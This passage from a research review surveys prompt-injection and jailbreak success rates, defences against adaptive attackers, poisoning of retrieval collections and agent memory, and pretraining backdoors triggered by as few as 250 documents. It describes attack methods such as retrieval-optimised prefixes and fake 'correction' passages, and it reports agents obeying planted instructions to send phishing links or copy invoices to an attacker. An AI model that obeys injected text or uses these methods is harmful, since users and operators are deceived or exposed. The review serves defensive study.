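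Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals because a model may refuse to email passwords to a stranger only because the request is dangerous, and still be bad at ignoring instructions in a tool's output. The drawback is that their success rates don't measure harm. The same model might log a false blood pressure reading but refuse to make a bank transfer.

### Rates on recent models

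Xu and colleagues ran 13 jailbreak methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The average success rate across methods ranged from 16.8 per cent for o1-mini to 61.9 per cent for a small model from Mistral. Their figures support their claim of a leap in robustness between older and newer models for only some developers. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from 2025, averaged 61.8 per cent, slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The averages also make the best models look safer than they are, since an attacker can choose the method that works. The most successful method reached 68.5 per cent on o1-mini and 79.5 per cent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

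Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeed even more often. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, tested ten models with an automated attack that runs several conversations in parallel and drops the unpromising ones. The attack tried the 100 JailbreakBench requests on each model, using up to six conversations per request and up to five turns in each. It succeeded in 839 of the 1,000 cases, and the experiment cost about $2,400. Against six of the models, it succeeded on 96 to 100 per cent of requests. Model size made no visible difference, and the attack succeeded on every request against both a Google model with 12 billion weights and a Mistral model with 675 billion.

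Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that reasons at length before it answers, was the most resistant. It complied with 42 per cent of requests, compared with 97 per cent for the ordinary Kimi K2. Young attributes the difference to the reasoning, which is plausible, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and differences in their training may explain part of the gap.

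These models are now at least a year old, and the ten that Young tested included none of the closed flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra handles requests from adversarial red-teaming more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers publish their own prompt injection figures, usually in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The technology site VentureBeat reported the February 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the company Digital Applied (2026) summarised the June figures for Claude Fable 5. The table shows these alongside Kurakin and colleagues' results with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model.

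| Model and setting | Tries per scenario | Attack success (per cent) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, unrelated tool call | 150 | 13 | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon, unrelated tool call | up to 320 | 34 | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, unrelated tool call | up to 320 | 90 | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, unrelated tool call | up to 320 | 99 | Kurakin and colleagues |
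| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6 (57.1 with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 | 0.41 | Digital Applied |

The rows cannot be used to rank the companies, because the tasks, attackers and goals all differ. Comparisons within one developer's tests are more reliable. The figure for Opus 4.6 rose from 0 per cent to 78.6 per cent when the setting changed from restricted coding to a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference in OpenAI's results, with a low failure rate for injections typed into the chat and higher rates for those arriving through tools and outside content.

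The earlier formula for repeated tries is only a rough guide, as the Opus 4.6 figures also show. If each try had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would succeed in 98 per cent of scenarios within 20 tries. The actual figure was 78.6 per cent after 200 tries, so some scenarios must be much harder than others, and a new try often fails for the same reason as the last.

An attacker's strength matters as much as its number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues used a team of 16 AI agents that share notes and a leaderboard of the best attempts so far. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack at 150 tries when the agents were weaker Gemini models, but attacks succeeded in 13 per cent of scenarios when the agents were Gemini 4 Argon itself. Resistance to old attacks is evidently a poor guide to resistance to new ones. Attacks carried over from a public contest run by the security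 company Gray Swan have a success rate below 1 per cent against recent Gemini models, and Anthropic announced in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so a deployed product should do better than the results in the table. In a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The same model without them had failed in 99 of 100 scenarios, though against a stronger attacker with a larger budget.

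### Defences against an attacker who adapts

The simplest defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks off parts of the input with special characters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but attacks that an automated search had adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

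#### Input classifiers

An input classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time. Their search used each classifier's confidence score, which a real attacker often can't see. But people in the competition also beat the classifiers, and many of their successful texts resembled routine office notes. A classifier strict enough to stop those would also block many real office notes. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of defence, because they take little compute and stop careless attackers.

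Some detectors, such as Hidden State Guard, examine the numbers that a model computes while reading a prompt. Xu and colleagues tested five jailbreak defences on two small open models and found that Hidden State Guard worked best. For 11 attack methods, it stopped at least 96 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it stopped fewer than half for a multi-turn method and for one that uses other languages. None of the 13 methods was designed to beat it, so these figures are probably optimistic.

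#### Training on an instruction hierarchy

Developers also train models to give the operator's system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over text from tools and web pages. Training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one. Two research defences, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, teach models to separate instructions from data. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2 per cent attack success rate on AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues raised to 96 per cent. Their attack worked in every case against StruQ, often by presenting the planted text as a message from the system. This exploits the ranking that developers try to teach.

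Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed list of attacks failed but training against attacks that kept improving gave some real protection. Developers have moved in that direction. OpenAI gave its browser agent, Atlas, a newly hardened model after internal testing found a new class of injection, but warned that the problem was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). The drop from 90 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 34 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon suggests that models can improve a good deal, whatever mix of training and general ability caused it.

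#### Replies from newer defences

Other researchers have found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against indirect injection and beat each one more than half the time. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that let through few fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive ones on a small model.

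Newer defence papers tend to test against attacks adapted to the defence, with mixed success. *MINE* (2026) presents a filter that removes suspicious passages from a document. An attack designed with full knowledge of the filter succeeded 4.76 per cent of the time on one test set and 23.20 per cent on another. That is encouraging, but the defence's own authors designed the attack, and it follows one fixed plan. *RAISED* (2026) describes a new training method and an attempt to break it with an adaptive attack program. For most combinations of model and defence, the program never scored, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness, because a stronger attacker might have succeeded.

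#### Limits outside the model

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker and to restrict what happens next. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences on models that had been given secrets to keep, using more than 20,000 attacks from an attacker that learned from its failures. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. When ordinary program code checked each answer before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The result is impressive but narrow, because a program can search an answer for a known password but has no comparable way to spot bad advice.

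For agents, which act through tools, the equivalent is to limit their actions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a hotel, and the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passport scan. In CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before anything reads the email, so the hidden instruction can't add a step for forwarding files. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from the email. A conventional program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a policy.

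Such designs are less suited to the many useful tasks that require an agent to change its plan after reading something, and someone has to write the policies. They also don't protect the content of the answer, so the email can still make the summary false. It is less clear how well they withstand determined attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for CaMeL and a similar system, Progent, and treats the question as open. It lists possible weak points, including forged labels for the source of data and messages that persuade the user to approve a bad action.

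### What a success rate hides

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to study than the older attacks on image classifiers. In the image experiments, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and success meant a wrong label, which anyone could check. A jailbreaker can type anything and succeeds by getting a "harmful" answer, which is harder to verify than a wrong label.

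People disagree about which outputs count as harmful. If a user supplies a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is dangerous but teaches the user nothing. Wei and colleagues counted any answer that stayed on the forbidden topic, without checking its accuracy. Anthropic took a stricter view when a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already publicly available. Those general answers could still have counted as successes under Wei and colleagues' test.

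Automated judges also introduce errors. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, and that a prompt that fools the model may also fool the judge. A defence can also guarantee itself a perfect score by screening its answers with the same model that later judges them. Xu and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings. The best judge's success rate differed from the rate based on human ratings by 0.34 percentage points, while a simple yes-or-no judge's differed by 11.66.

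In Young's study, DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged whether they succeeded. On a sample of 500 conversations, it agreed with an independent safety classifier 78.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek alone labelled 74 conversations harmful, and the classifier alone labelled 32 harmful. If the classifier was right each time, DeepSeek inflated the success rate in that sample by about eight percentage points. Correcting for this would lower the headline figure of 83.9 per cent without changing the overall result much, but an error of that size could easily reverse the order of two defences that score 5 and 10 per cent.

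Closed models also change without notice. A company may patch its model or add a filter the week after a paper appears. Rando and colleagues note that outsiders often can't tell which version they are testing, or whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. If a result fails to replicate, it may have been wrong originally, or the company may have fixed the problem. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to understand attacks scientifically should work on smaller, formally defined problems. They also see value in less formal demonstrations if the potential harm is clear and immediate.

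### Text that reaches the model for free

Every test in this section starts with the hostile text already in the model's context, which is realistic for a typed jailbreak or an email the assistant is sure to read.

The test by Kurakin and colleagues gives the attacker a good deal more help than someone would have when planting a web page or a file in a large collection. They place the attacker's text in the last tool result, immediately before the model acts, and the attacker can replay the same user request up to 320 times and see a score after each try. Someone who plants a web page has to guess the user's task and normally sees none of the conversation in which the page appears.

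The test can undercount successful attacks because it examines only the model's next step. If the model ignored an instruction at first and followed it three steps later, the test would count the attack as a failure.

Gemini 4 Argon's 34 per cent is therefore the success rate for a text that is certain to reach the model, after up to 320 attempts to improve it. These experiments don't measure how well a text would do if the attacker couldn't test it first, or how often a search would return it.

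## Experiments on retrieved documents: getting a planted text selected

A planted document works only if a search returns it and the model then does what the attacker wants. Researchers can measure the two steps separately, and some texts do very well at one but fail completely at the other.

### Two tests for one text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for most later experiments. Its "retrieval condition" requires the planted text to be among the few passages most similar to the question. Its "generation condition" requires the model to give the attacker's chosen answer when it reads the text.

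These requirements can conflict. A copy of the question matches it as closely as any text can, but contains no answer. A fluent false passage might lead the model to the wrong answer but rank too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two pieces of text, one to rank high and one to carry the false claim. In the simpler version of the attack, the first piece is the question itself. A language model writes the second piece, which is about 30 words long. For the question of who heads OpenAI, it wrote a false report that Tim Cook of Apple had taken the job.

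The experiments used three public collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. For each of 100 questions per collection, the researchers chose a wrong answer and planted five texts supporting it. The search returned five passages, and the model answered from those. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave the chosen wrong answer to 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions in the three collections. Seven other models gave that answer 88 to 98 per cent of the time.

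The comparison with other kinds of planted text shows why both conditions matter. These are the results for the smallest collection, Natural Questions:

| Planted text | Planted share of the five retrieved passages (per cent) | Attack success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100 | 3 |
| Meaningless characters optimised for ranking | 99 | 1 |
| The false passage alone | 48 | 69 |
| An instruction to give the false answer, including the question | 73 | 62 |
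| The question and the false passage | 96 | 97 |

The false passage alone took just under half the places but succeeded on 69 per cent of questions. Some of those successes must have come from searches that also returned genuine passages, so the attack can work without filling every place.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in the simpler version can't read the collection, query the model or inspect the search software, but does know the exact question and can add five documents about it. The attack's success depends mostly on these two assumptions. Five documents are about 0.0002 per cent of a collection of 2.7 million, but they can be all the retrieved text the model receives.

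The reported rate therefore applies only to the questions the attacker chose. Distorting the answers to 1,000 questions this way would take 5,000 planted texts. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3 per cent of them, and none of the answers changed. This narrowness limits the damage, but it also means that an operator who tests the system with ordinary questions will probably see nothing wrong.

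The attack still succeeded on most questions after GPT-4 rephrased them, though its success rates fell from 97, 99 and 91 per cent to 87, 93 and 79. It was less effective against an agent that wrote its own search queries, succeeding on 52 to 72 per cent of questions, depending on the collection.

### Attacks with a single document

Planting five texts for every question is demanding for an attacker, and later researchers reduced the number. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed one text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept that limit and presented the planted text as a correction to established knowledge. One example concerns the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, in which Greg Wise played Mr Willoughby. The planted passage says that older cast lists credit Wise, cites fabricated "newly catalogued" studio contracts as proof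 that the lists are wrong, and adds that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant. If the search also returns an honest passage naming Wise, the planted passage gives the model an explanation for the conflict.

This attack succeeded 61 to 91 per cent of the time across three datasets and four small models. In the same tests, Zou and colleagues' method, limited to one text per question, succeeded 22 to 46 per cent of the time.

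The high figures should be treated with great caution because the collections were tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones. Planted texts took 47 per cent of the retrieved places, about what a random draw would give when nearly half the collection is planted. The result of 86 to 91 per cent on that dataset is therefore good evidence about whether models believe the story, but almost no evidence about whether a search would find it.

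The test on MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, is more informative. A planted text reached the top five results for 66 per cent of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61 to 63 per cent. Since a planted text can't work unless the search returns it, the models must have given its false answer at least nine times in ten when they received it. Most of the failures occurred because the search didn't return the planted text.

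A high rank doesn't guarantee that a planted text will fool the model. On Natural Questions, texts made by the older method ranked first in 90 per cent of searches but fooled Llama 3 8B on only 32 per cent of questions. The fake corrections ranked first in 47 per cent of searches and fooled it on 88 per cent of questions.

### Changing the question as well

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, removed the need to guess what people will ask. Their attacker plants passages about one question they choose, then adds that question and an instruction to answer it to whatever the user types. The search therefore finds the planted passages, and the instruction directs the model to use them.

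On Natural Questions, this attack succeeded 96 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 80 to 100 per cent for Zou and colleagues' method. An optimised prompt without planted passages almost never produced the attacker's answer on that dataset.

The combination probably adds little to the practical threat. The attacker must control something between the user and the system, such as a browser plugin or a server that relays messages, and anyone in that position could replace the question or the answer directly. Users would also easily notice the output. In the paper's example, the attacker wants the system to name Michael Bay as the director of *Inception*, so a user who asked about something unrelated, such as lighthouses, would get the name of a film director. The experiment is better evidence of how such attacks work, since it shows that text added to a query can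 redirect the search as well as the model.

### The retrieval barrier

A search is less likely to retrieve hidden instructions than false facts. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval, a step that most experiments on indirect prompt injection skip. They planted a single text in each of 11 standard collections and asked ordinary questions. A text that consisted only of the instruction never appeared among the top five results.

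To be retrieved, a planted text p must satisfy

similarity(q, p) > similarity(q, d₅)

where d₅ is the honest document that would otherwise rank fifth. In one set of measurements an instruction without any addition had a similarity to the question of about −0.1. The fifth honest document typically scored far higher, with an average of about 0.64 in the easiest collection to attack. An order to ignore other sources has nothing to do with, say, clinical trials, so its vector lies nowhere near a question about them.

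Chang and colleagues got a planted instruction selected by putting a short string of words, usually about ten, in front of it. A search program generated many strings, scored each one with the embedding model, and then generated more like those that scored best. With the string added, a single text reached the top five nearly every time in most of the collections. In the harder collections, a string of about 15 words typically got it there more than 80 per cent of the time. Each question cost as little as $0.21 in fees.

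The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the scores of the genuine documents did. In MS MARCO, the fifth genuine document scored 0.75 on average when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A company with several good documents on a subject is therefore harder to attack on that subject than one with a large archive that barely mentions it.

The attacker also has to know or guess the embedding model. A string built for a small Qwen model worked only 10 per cent of the time on OpenAI's, but strings built for OpenAI's model worked on other models 74 per cent of the time on average. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine vector search with word matching or re-sort the results with a second model, and many commercial systems do one or both. They also did not test an easier attack, in which someone who owns a useful page on the right subject adds an instruction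 to it. The page may rank well because of its existing content.

The same study also tested how the planted text affected the model's actions. The researchers planted one email in a real employee's mailbox from the Enron archive and had assistants built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer ten ordinary questions about the mail. The search returned the planted email almost every time. A single assistant ran the attacker's program in 2 to 4 per cent of trials, but it sent a phishing link to the user's contacts in more than 90 per cent. A team of agents ran the program in 72 to 80 per cent of trials, possibly because the agent that executes code received its instructions from another agent and never received the email itself. These rates are rough because there were only ten questions, but the differences are too large to be noise.

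### Measuring the search by itself

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested only the search step, without asking a model to answer. This let them change one condition at a time. They used several search methods and 623 questions on two small scientific collections, SciFact and NFCorpus. The figures below are mostly for a hybrid method that merges a word-matching ranking with a vector ranking.

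Planted texts containing the full question reached the top ten for every SciFact question and for 91 per cent of NFCorpus questions. For 162 longer SciFact questions, Sung and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew only a few of the significant words. Knowing two random words, a fifth of the total on average, was enough for 39.5 per cent of these questions, and knowing four was enough for 89.5 per cent. An attacker with only a rough idea of the question can therefore still do well, at least with five documents per question.

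**Number of documents.** On SciFact, one planted document was enough to reach the top ten every time. The main effect of planting more was to push legitimate documents down the ranking. The share of questions with a relevant document in the top ten fell from 66 per cent without an attack to 65 per cent with one planted document and 55 per cent with five.

**Extent of contamination.** When the collection contained five planted texts for each question, planted documents made up 22 to 31 per cent of it, and searches for one question began to return texts written for another. On NFCorpus, planted documents filled an average of seven of the ten vector search results.

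The percentage of poison in a collection is evidently a poor measure of danger. In the tests that attacked one SciFact question at a time, five planted texts made up 0.1 per cent of the collection but half of the top ten results. The study also found that adding a hostile instruction to a copy of the question barely changed its rank in word-matching search, so the rank was due almost entirely to the copied question.

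Both collections hold only a few thousand documents, but this is less of a worry because Chang and colleagues found that collection size matters little.

### False facts and hidden instructions

A model that never obeyed instructions in retrieved documents could still repeat the false claim that Hugh Grant played Willoughby. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, the system prompt told the model to answer from the supplied passages and to admit ignorance if they contained no answer. The model gave the wrong answer because it followed those instructions. Training it to trust documents less would help against this attack, but would also make it worse at supplying facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data, which is the purpose of retrieval.

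A filter that looks for commands won't catch a false cast list, because the list contains none. A filter for odd wording does little better. Zou and colleagues tested one based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The planted texts, which GPT-4 had written, read fluently, and a threshold strict enough to catch most of them also rejected a large share of genuine texts.

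*Cordon-MAS* (2026) proposes converting retrieved text into structured claims before any agent can act on it. This removes the free-form wording that can carry instructions. However, a false date is already a claim, so it would look like any other after conversion. A separate step has to check whether it is true, usually by comparing it with other sources or establishing who wrote it.

### When an assistant remembers the text

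Many assistants now keep notes about their users and search those notes in later conversations. An attacker who gets a false note into this memory no longer needs the original document.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied this with documents such as news articles, code and legal filings. Each contained text designed to make the assistant store something untrue about the user. A marketing page, for example, might plant the memory that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The attacker can't see the memory or take part in any later conversation. Three things then have to happen:

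P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved later | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

Storing the note is an input attack under this report's rule, because the user gave the assistant the document to read. Every later step depends on retrieval.

GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8 per cent of tests and Kimi K2.6 in 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, storing it in only 15 of the 200 tests aimed at an agent's actions. When a later search retrieved a false memory, agents acted as the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations, depending on the model. For systems in which separate software manages the memory, every step of the attack succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of the tests of conversational behaviour. Some defences reduced how often models stored false memories, but they worked unevenly across models and against adaptive attacks.

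Early attacks on memory assumed conditions that favoured the attacker. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises one that needed an agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which any system that deletes duplicates would prevent. Newer attacks take this kind of filtering into account. *MemPoison* (2026), for example, presents one designed to work on memory systems that store only selected information.

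*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single hostile tool result through sequences of up to 60 tasks. None of the five memory systems compared was immune, though the effects differed considerably between them. Tailoring the hostile text to the memory system raised the attack's success by roughly 2 to 31 per cent.

Their most useful distinction is between persistence, where the original note stays in memory and keeps being retrieved, and propagation, where the agent writes new notes containing the same malicious content. Suppose a hostile email leads an assistant to record that the user wants all invoices copied to the attacker's address. The next time the assistant sends an invoice, it copies in the attacker, and it may then save a summary of what it did. That would create a second note that looks like a record of normal work.

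This is difficult to prevent by design, because an assistant that remembers more is usually more useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that policies of storing and retrieving freely help agents with long tasks but also give attackers more opportunities. Existing defences against prompt injection only partly covered these attacks.

### Keeping planted texts out of the results

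#### Restricting the sources

All of these attacks require the attacker's text to be in the collection or in something the assistant has been asked to read. An operator can stop an outsider from planting text in the collection by accepting documents only from vetted authors. This is probably the strongest defence for a company's product manuals, which few people need to edit.

Accepting text only from vetted authors reduces coverage. A search of the open web would lose most of its usefulness under that restriction, and a mailbox has to accept messages from strangers. Vetting also doesn't protect against insiders, whom Zou and colleagues include among the possible attackers of a private collection.

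#### Checking the ranking

Another approach is to treat a very close match between a document and a question as suspicious. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting any document that contained nearly all of the question's words, giving rare words more weight. A threshold of 95 per cent removed every text built around the full question, as expected, because those texts contain all of its words.

They measured how much the filter worsened retrieval using a ranking score from 0 to 1, which is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the list. On clean collections, the filter lowered the score from 0.465 to 0.440 for SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.134 for NFCorpus. NFCorpus questions are short, so a legitimate document on the subject may easily contain every word of the question.

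Even with this filter, 78 per cent of SciFact questions still had a planted text in the top ten when the attacker used only four words of the question. A threshold of 40 per cent cut that to about 5 per cent, but it also cut the clean ranking score to 0.082, which makes the search engine barely useful. A method that re-sorts the results for variety didn't keep out any planted texts.

Rewording the user's question before the search takes fewer resources but is less effective. In most of the collections that Chang and colleagues tested, it lowered retrieval of the planted text by under 10 percentage points, and this reduction disappeared when the attacker prepared for several wordings. Removing exact duplicates had no effect on the attack by Zou and colleagues because their five planted texts all differed.

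Retrieving more passages weakens the attack because the planted texts make up a smaller share of what the model reads. With 50 passages instead of five, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA, the middle-sized collection, fell from 99 to 41 per cent. However, the model has to read ten times as much for every question, and an attacker can respond by planting more texts.

### Answering from separate documents

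If a model reads all the passages together, one persuasive false passage can affect how it interprets the others. RobustRAG, a 2024 design by Xiang and colleagues described in *Cordon-MAS*, splits the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer from its own group.

This makes a mathematical guarantee possible. Take the simplest version, in which each passage gets one vote. Suppose that without an attack the right answer gets a votes and the most popular wrong answer gets b. Each planted passage can at worst push out a passage that voted correctly and add a vote for the wrong answer. With m planted passages the right answer is certain to win if

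a − m > b + m, or a − b > 2m

If seven of ten passages give the right date and one gives a wrong one, the right date leads by six votes. Replacing two of the correct passages with planted ones that give the same wrong date cuts the lead to two, with five votes against three. Replacing three produces a tie.

The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, including convincing lies and hidden instructions, and no filter discussed so far offers this. An attacker who knows the defence gains nothing from better wording. But the guarantee depends entirely on m. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which offers a proof for a related method, justifies a limit on the poisoned share by noting that heavily poisoning a database would be expensive. That is true of the database as a whole but less reassuring about the top ten results, where Sung and colleagues found five planted texts after poisoning only 0.1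 per cent of the collection. Zou and colleagues filled all five places with planted texts, which leaves no clean passages for a vote to draw on.

Voting also needs several genuine passages that each contain the answer. If only one document contains the fact, the correct answer leads by a single vote, and one planted passage can cancel that lead. If a question requires combining two documents that are in different groups, both groups may fail to produce the right answer. The model also has to run once per group instead of once per question.

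### Tracing a wrong answer

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a system for finding the text that caused a bad answer. The system logs everything the model read. After someone reports a wrong answer, it hides suspicious stretches of text one at a time and runs the model again. If hiding a sentence removes the wrong answer, that sentence is probably responsible.

Most earlier methods identify only the passage, and deleting a whole passage because of one planted sentence may discard a good deal of accurate information. The system avoids this by identifying the sentence. In tests with five kinds of attack and six models, it had the best balance between finding the right text and not flagging too much. It works without access to the model's weights, but it needs complete logs and repeated runs of the model for each incident. It also relies on a user noticing the error, so a plausible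 lie about a minor fact may never be investigated.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to catch the poison before the model answers. Their program, TRACE, calculates how strongly each token in a document affects the model's readiness to begin an answer:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ

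Here y is a fixed opening such as "Yes, the answer is:", x is the document and xᵢ is the vector for one of its tokens. TRACE raises an alarm if the same influential words appear in several retrieved documents. Those words are often the attacker's chosen answer.

At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95 to 100 per cent of the poisoned searches across three models. It took about a second per question on two of the models and nine seconds on the third. At a more balanced setting, it detected 88 per cent and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of clean searches. At those rates, if 10 in every 10,000 searches were poisoned, an operator would get about nine true alarms and 1,300 false ones.

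In a small test with 17 sets of documents that all supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39 per cent. The method depends on repetition, so it suits attacks that plant five texts per question better than attacks that plant only one, which provide little repetition. It also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

### Deleting the poison

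After a successful trace, the operator deletes the document and rebuilds the index, without having to retrain the model. The operator can then ask the original question again to check whether the answer is now right.

The main difficulty in removing planted texts is finding all of them. An attacker may have planted five differently worded texts for one question, so deleting the highest-ranked one can move the next into its place. A collection that copies pages from the web will copy the planted page again at the next update unless the operator blocks the page's address.

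Agent memory is the hardest case to clean up. If the assistant that copied invoices to an attacker has since written ten summaries of its work, it may keep copying them even after the operator deletes the first false note. The operator has to trace every note the assistant wrote after reading the false one, or restore the memory to an earlier date and lose any accurate information the assistant has saved since.

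## Experiments on pretraining data: how many poisoned documents it takes

A planted document may be a fifth of the text that a search returns, but in pretraining it is one of billions. Until 2025, experiments on pretraining therefore assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. Under that assumption, training on more data protects a model, because the attacker has to place more documents to reach the same share.

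### A tenth of one per cent

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let an attacker control 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights, then turned them into chatbots by fine-tuning on clean data. They tested each of four attacks on a separate set of models. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private prompt or answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to make the model favour one product over another or get a fact wrong.

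All the attacks except the jailbreak still had a measurable effect after the clean fine-tuning. When the trigger was present, the gibberish attack ruined up to 100 per cent of answers. It worked about as well when only 0.01 per cent of the data was poisoned, and it still clearly worked at 0.001 per cent. The jailbreak trigger often made the models incoherent, but no more likely than clean models to give harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models, which had been trained on only about 5 per cent of the full dataset, were too weak to learn such a complicated pattern.

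Every model in the study was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a share of 0.001 per cent always meant a million poisoned tokens. The experiments therefore couldn't show whether the attacks' success depended on the share of poisoned tokens or on their number.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by holding the number fixed while the clean data grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each run with three random seeds (numbers that set the random choices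 in training), which produced 72 models.

A poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says this behaviour is convenient to study because it appears in a model that has only been pretrained. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can be measured reliably only after further training.

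The test measures gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it))

Here n is the number of tokens in the text. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out excerpts with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, because text at that level was visibly degraded.

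The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where the increase at the end of training was above 200. The increase was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the others. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this dilution gave it no visible protection.

The two largest models began to break down after training on slightly more than 100 poisoned documents, which is consistent with the attack's failure in runs that had only 100. For the 600-million-parameter model, doubling the clean data did not noticeably change the number of poisoned documents needed before it began to break down.

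The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the share works out as follows:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent would have to place 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents.

| Weights | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share (per cent) | Documents in a 0.1 per cent share |
|---|---|---|---|
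| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035 | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001 | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003 | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016 | 155,000 |

Zhang and colleagues' results are reasonably consistent with this. Their smallest clearly effective dose was a million tokens, the same order of magnitude as 420,000.

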